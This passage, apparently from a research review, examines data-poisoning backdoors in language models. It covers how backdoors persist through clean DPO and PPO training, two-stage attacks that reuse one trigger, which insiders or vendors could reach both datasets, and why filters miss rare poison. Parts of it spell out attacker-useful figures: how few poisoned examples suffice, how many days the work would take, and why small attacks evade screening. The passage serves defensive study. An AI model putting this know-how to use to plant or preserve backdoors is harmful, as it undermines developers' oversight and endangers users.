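Most of the experiments so far measured an attack right after the poisoned training stage. A real developer often trains the model further, and may also have screened the data beforehand. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how well an attack keeps working after further clean training or a defence. They treat persistence as separate from efficiency, because an attack that needs very few examples may still stop working after the next stage.

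### Clean training after poisoned SFT

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether poisoning persists in four models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. They poisoned some of the 4,500 refusals in the SFT data by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Right after SFT with 90 poisoned refusals (2 percent of the refusals), the models obeyed more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the phrase and almost none that didn't.

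They then trained the models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data, the same source that Rando and Tramèr used. When these pairs were clean, both DPO and PPO cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in all four models. Raising the SFT poison to 4 percent of the refusals, or 180 examples, still left the success rate at zero after clean DPO in the smallest model.

A contractor could therefore slip 90 bad answers into the SFT data and have no effect on the released model. The same may be true of the few dozen examples that were enough to implant a backdoor in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, who also tried removing some of their backdoors. They took the GPT-3.5 model that switched to German after a trigger and trained it on clean examples in which German questions had English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below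 30 percent. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

In both studies, the clean data trained the model directly against the behavior the attacker wanted. Anthropic's pairs contain tens of thousands of conversations in which someone tried to provoke a harmful answer and an annotator preferred the safer response. Souly and colleagues' examples taught the model to stop answering in German. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have little reason to include the German examples, but nearly every developer trains models to refuse harmful requests. Later training may therefore be unusually likely to weaken a backdoor that produces harmful answers.

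Clean training on other subjects seems less effective. Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data so that a file path triggered a malicious command. The attack on their 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0 percent of the time after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent. Later training barely weakened either backdoor. Because the poison was in the pretraining data, these results don't show whether a backdoor from a few dozen SFT examples would be as durable.

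*Thought-Transfer* reports a result between these extremes. Its attack on a small Qwen model still succeeded more than half the time after two passes of DPO on 10,000 clean pairs of mathematical reasoning. The clean training weakened the attack but also lowered the model's benchmark scores.

Training on relevant clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor either. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some backdoors that unlock harmful answers become almost useless after one round of renewed safety training, while others remain effective after several. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also cites backdoors that survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Neither DPO nor PPO should therefore be relied on to remove every backdoor.

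Developers who skip preference tuning don't get even this protection, because there is no obvious reason why training that only rewards correct maths or working code would remove a backdoor involving harmful requests. An attacker with 90 SFT examples would therefore prefer to target one of these developers.

### Poison in two stages

The outcome changed when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data with the same trigger phrase. The table gives their DPO results for the smallest Qwen model. The counts assume they used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data.

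| SFT poison (share of refusals) | DPO poison (share of pairs) | Sum of the two rates | Poisoned examples in total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | none | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 2.5% | about 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (about 425) | 1.5% | about 450 | 100% |
| none | 1.5% (about 640) | 1.5% | about 640 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (about 850) | 2% | about 850 | 100% |

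The attack whose two poison rates add up to 2.5 percent did worse than the one whose rates add up to 1.5 percent. Its smaller number of poisoned examples explains most of this surprising result.

Counting examples also strengthens the case for splitting the poison. The split attack needed about 450 examples to reach 100 percent, while an attack on DPO alone reached 92.8 percent with about 640. But the difference is only 18 of the 250 test prompts, on one small model. The best comparison for judging the 22 SFT examples is an attack with 1 percent DPO poison alone, which Sanderson and colleagues say fell short of 100 percent.

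The amount of DPO poison needed varies widely between studies. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed about 4 to 5 percent when they chose pairs at random, compared with the 2 percent that was enough here. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), even 10 percent had only limited success at making models express a negative view of AI. Yet after DPO, the two models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7 and 99.6 percent of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5 and 1.3 percent. One explanation in the paper is that DPO raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one without necessarily making it likely, so a model can learn to prefer the attacker's answer and still rarely write either one.

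Under PPO, the two attacks depended on each other. In Llama 3, poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's pairs did little unless the SFT data was also poisoned. With both, the model gave harmful answers after the trigger, and about 22 poisoned SFT examples were enough for a clear effect. According to the text, the smallest Qwen model was entirely resistant even with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned, but that model also appears in the caption of a figure showing a successful combined attack. The Llama results support the main finding whether the text or the caption is right.

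Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, but their combined attacks don't really establish this. In those runs, poisoned DPO or PPO began while the SFT backdoor was still working, so the poisoned stage may have preserved it instead of reviving it. A better test is to remove the backdoor first and then try to revive it. They came close to this in a three-stage experiment that used poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model couldn't reactivate it, though traces may remain in the model.

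A backdoor planted during DPO survived into the PPO stage when the reward model was also poisoned. Poison added at a later stage goes through less clean training afterward, so a preference annotator may be better placed to plant a lasting backdoor than someone who writes SFT answers.

### Who could reach both stages

The paper's strong results come from attacks that share a trigger, although it presents the threat as several attackers at different stages. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger, the attacks did little to strengthen each other. In one test, they poisoned 1 percent of the refusals with one phrase and 1 percent of the DPO pairs with another. They scored Llama's answers with a clean reward model, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers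 together gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. Attackers working independently would be very unlikely to choose the same phrase, so this threat mostly requires one attacker with access to both datasets, or several who coordinate.

The attack would take little labour. At 96 comparisons a day, 425 pairs would take about four and a half days, and 22 written answers perhaps another day or two. Getting the right kind of access to both stages is the harder part.

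OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors both wrote and ranked answers, but mostly for customers' prompts, so a dishonest contractor would have had few chances to add the same phrase at both stages. That contractor would also have needed to be assigned enough harmful requests.

If a developer reuses the preferred answers in a preference dataset as SFT examples, one dishonest label from an annotator affects both stages. *Best-of-Venom* reused data this way, as did Rando and Tramèr in their experiments. The annotator still can't write the answers, so the SFT poison is weaker than the harmful answers that Sanderson and colleagues inserted.

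Organisations that publish datasets for both stages are a more serious risk. An insider at the Allen Institute, or someone who took over its account, could put the same trigger in both the SFT and the DPO data for Olmo 3. A vendor with contracts for both written answers and preference labels would have similar access, as would a developer's own employee. These attackers could add 22 answers and 425 pairs with little work. But the experiment used only one dataset size, so it can't show whether 425 pairs would be enough in a much larger dataset.

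### The conflict over poisoned reward models

Rando and Tramèr reported that a backdoor appeared after PPO when they poisoned about 5 percent of the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5 percent alone almost never worked. The two experiments were otherwise quite similar. Both used Anthropic's harmlessness data, poisoned random pairs by adding a trigger and swapping the answers, reused the same prompts for PPO, and normally made one pass over them.

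An obvious difference is the SFT data. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned their models on the preferred answers from the poisoned dataset, so at a 5 percent poison rate, about 2,130 triggered prompts with harmful answers also went into SFT. In Sanderson and colleagues' terms, this was a combined attack on two stages. SFT on those examples alone produced no general backdoor, but it may have made the model slightly more likely to write harmful answers after the trigger, which would give the reward model such answers to reward.

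Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that they included the poisoned SFT data for simplicity and that the attack works even with clean SFT data. They give no figures for how well that version worked or at what poisoning rate. If the footnote is right, the SFT poison can't fully explain why the attack works.

Other differences could also matter:

- Rando and Tramèr used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, while Sanderson and colleagues used newer ones.
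- "SUDO" is a rare word in ordinary requests, and the trigger phrase in the newer study consists of common words.
- Sanderson and colleagues trained on 4,500 explicit refusals before PPO, so their models may have been less likely to write a harmful answer for the reward model to reward.
- Sanderson and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the language model during PPO, instead of all its weights.

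The studies also define success differently. Rando and Tramèr looked for lower scores from a clean reward model, which a rude or thoughtless answer can also receive. Sanderson and colleagues mainly counted answers that complied with the request, and excluded nonsense. This difference probably explains little of the conflict, because Sanderson and colleagues also compared reward scores and found no clear effect in Llama without SFT poison.

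Repeating Rando and Tramèr's attack once with clean SFT data and once with poisoned SFT data could settle much of this. For now, 5 percent is better read as a rate that sometimes works than as a threshold for PPO. If the SFT poison was necessary, an annotator whose labels reach only the reward model would need more than 5 percent, and might still fail.

### Why rare poison is hard to screen

Screening takes place before training, and its results depend heavily on how much poison there is to find. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. If r is the poison rate, the share of flags that are correct is

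0.9r / ( 0.9r + 0.01(1 − r) )

For a dataset of one million examples, this gives:

| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged | Flags that are correct | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| 250 | 0.025% | 225 | about 10,000 | 2% | 25 |

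The filter is equally accurate in every row. When 5 percent of examples are poisoned, a person who read ten flagged examples would probably find eight poisoned ones and report the problem. With 250 poisoned examples, the same person would probably find none in ten and might reasonably decide that the filter was faulty. Reading all roughly 10,200 flagged examples at one a minute would take 170 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean example in 4,400. A test on 1,000 clean examples would be too small to confirm that accuracy.

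A developer could skip the human review and delete everything the filter flags. That would remove about 1 percent of the clean data at any of these poison rates, which might be acceptable. The loss could be worse than it looks if the filter mostly deletes examples on rare subjects. According to *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of filtering for image and text data, a filter can't simply delete whatever looks extreme, partly because some unusual examples are harmless.

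Automatic deletion would leave 25 of the 250 poisoned examples. The rough equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results predicts a success rate of about 63 percent for 25 poisoned examples among a million, down from 86 percent for 250. A million is far more than the 100,000 examples they tested, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they illustrate how a filter can catch 90 percent of the poison and still leave an attack fairly strong. If the filter caught 99 percent, two or three examples would remain and the predicted success rate would be almost zero. That filter would still leave 500 poisoned examples if the attack used 50,000.

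A small attack is therefore easier to disable by deletion than a large one if the filter catches the same share of the poison, but it may catch less. Many filters look for groups of examples that resemble each other or share an unusual pattern. Fifty thousand examples with a common trigger are conspicuous, but 250 might look like any of the small groups that occur naturally in a million examples, such as questions about one board game. A filter that always removes a fixed share of the data is also wasteful against a small attack, since one set for 5 percent poison would delete 50,000 examples to find 250.

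Records of who supplied each example can help a lot. Suppose all 250 poisoned examples came from one contributor who submitted 1,000 examples. The filter would flag about 23 percent of that person's work, compared with 1 percent of an honest contributor's. The developer would easily notice the difference, even though most flags across the whole dataset would be wrong. Draganov and colleagues also recommend combining information about the data's origin with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model. Tracing that origin is difficult for a developer who has merged public datasets without recording who wrote each example.

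### Defences tested at several poison rates

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested screening at three poison rates. The poison was conversations meant to make a model secretly favour a politician. They drew 100 random conversations from each dataset and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was. The table shows how many of the highest-rated conversations were poisoned.

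| Poison rate | Expected number of poisoned conversations in the sample | Highest-rated conversations | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.125 | 3 | 1 |

The share of flags that were correct fell from 71 to 60 to 33 percent. The samples are tiny, but the pattern matches the calculation. The model raised two false alarms each time and found roughly 30 to 50 percent of the poison expected in each sample. It may have been just as good at recognising poison at the lowest rate, but had less to find.

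Even 3.125 percent is 125 times the rate of 250 examples in a million. At the lower rate, a random sample of 100 conversations would have only a 2.5 percent chance of including a poisoned one. A developer would have to screen most of the dataset, which is feasible with a cheap model, but false alarms would again be a problem.

The share of poison caught by the filter in *TraceGuard* also fell. Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data. But for one attack, Li and colleagues found that it caught none of the poison at any of the four rates they tested between zero and 5 percent, even though it removed 10 percent of the dataset. Deleting the same amount at random would have removed about a tenth of the poison on average. The filter relies partly on how often a pattern recurs and how strongly the examples that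 share it affect training together, so it makes sense that it can miss poison when few examples share a pattern. Li and colleagues also report that it removes clean data from datasets that contain no poison.

A detector in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) performed better. It checks the inputs to a finished model for triggers instead of screening the training data. The main experiments poisoned half of the training data, which only someone who controlled the dataset could do. Other tests used rates from 10 percent down to 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, the detector still caught 97 percent of triggered inputs. At 0.1 percent, none of the three attacks worked, so there was no backdoor to detect.

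That result is encouraging for defending against attacks that weaken as the poison rate falls. It is less informative about an attack that still works with a few hundred examples in a very large dataset, because such an attack would combine a low rate with a working backdoor. Both this detector and *TraceGuard* were built for models that handle images as well as text, so neither result applies directly to preference pairs or written answers.

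*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether standard filters could find poison in written SFT data when the poison was meant to make a model leak private training data. The dataset had 5,040 clean examples on mathematics and 100 poisoned ones, a poison rate of about 2 percent, and the filters flagged the most unusual 2 percent of examples. Most configurations found no poison. The best missed more than half of it and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding all the poison with no false alarms. Filters can therefore fail at poison rates well above one example in several thousand.

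Filtering worked somewhat better for Wan and colleagues, also with about 2 percent poison. It gave moderate protection with some loss of accuracy. They point out that a real developer wouldn't know about the attack and would have to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution.

Some attacks get past filters mainly because the filters can't recognise the poison, rather than because it is rare. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues used filters that caught several older attacks, but neither those filters nor much stronger ones reliably stopped the new attack, even though most of the datasets contained only poisoned examples. A test at a high poison rate was therefore enough to expose the weakness, but a filter that passes such a test still needs to be tested at a low rate.

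Draganov and colleagues had more success by questioning the finished models. A judge model flagged a problem in every evaluation of the standard attack, but also in 30 percent of evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well on models with a backdoor.
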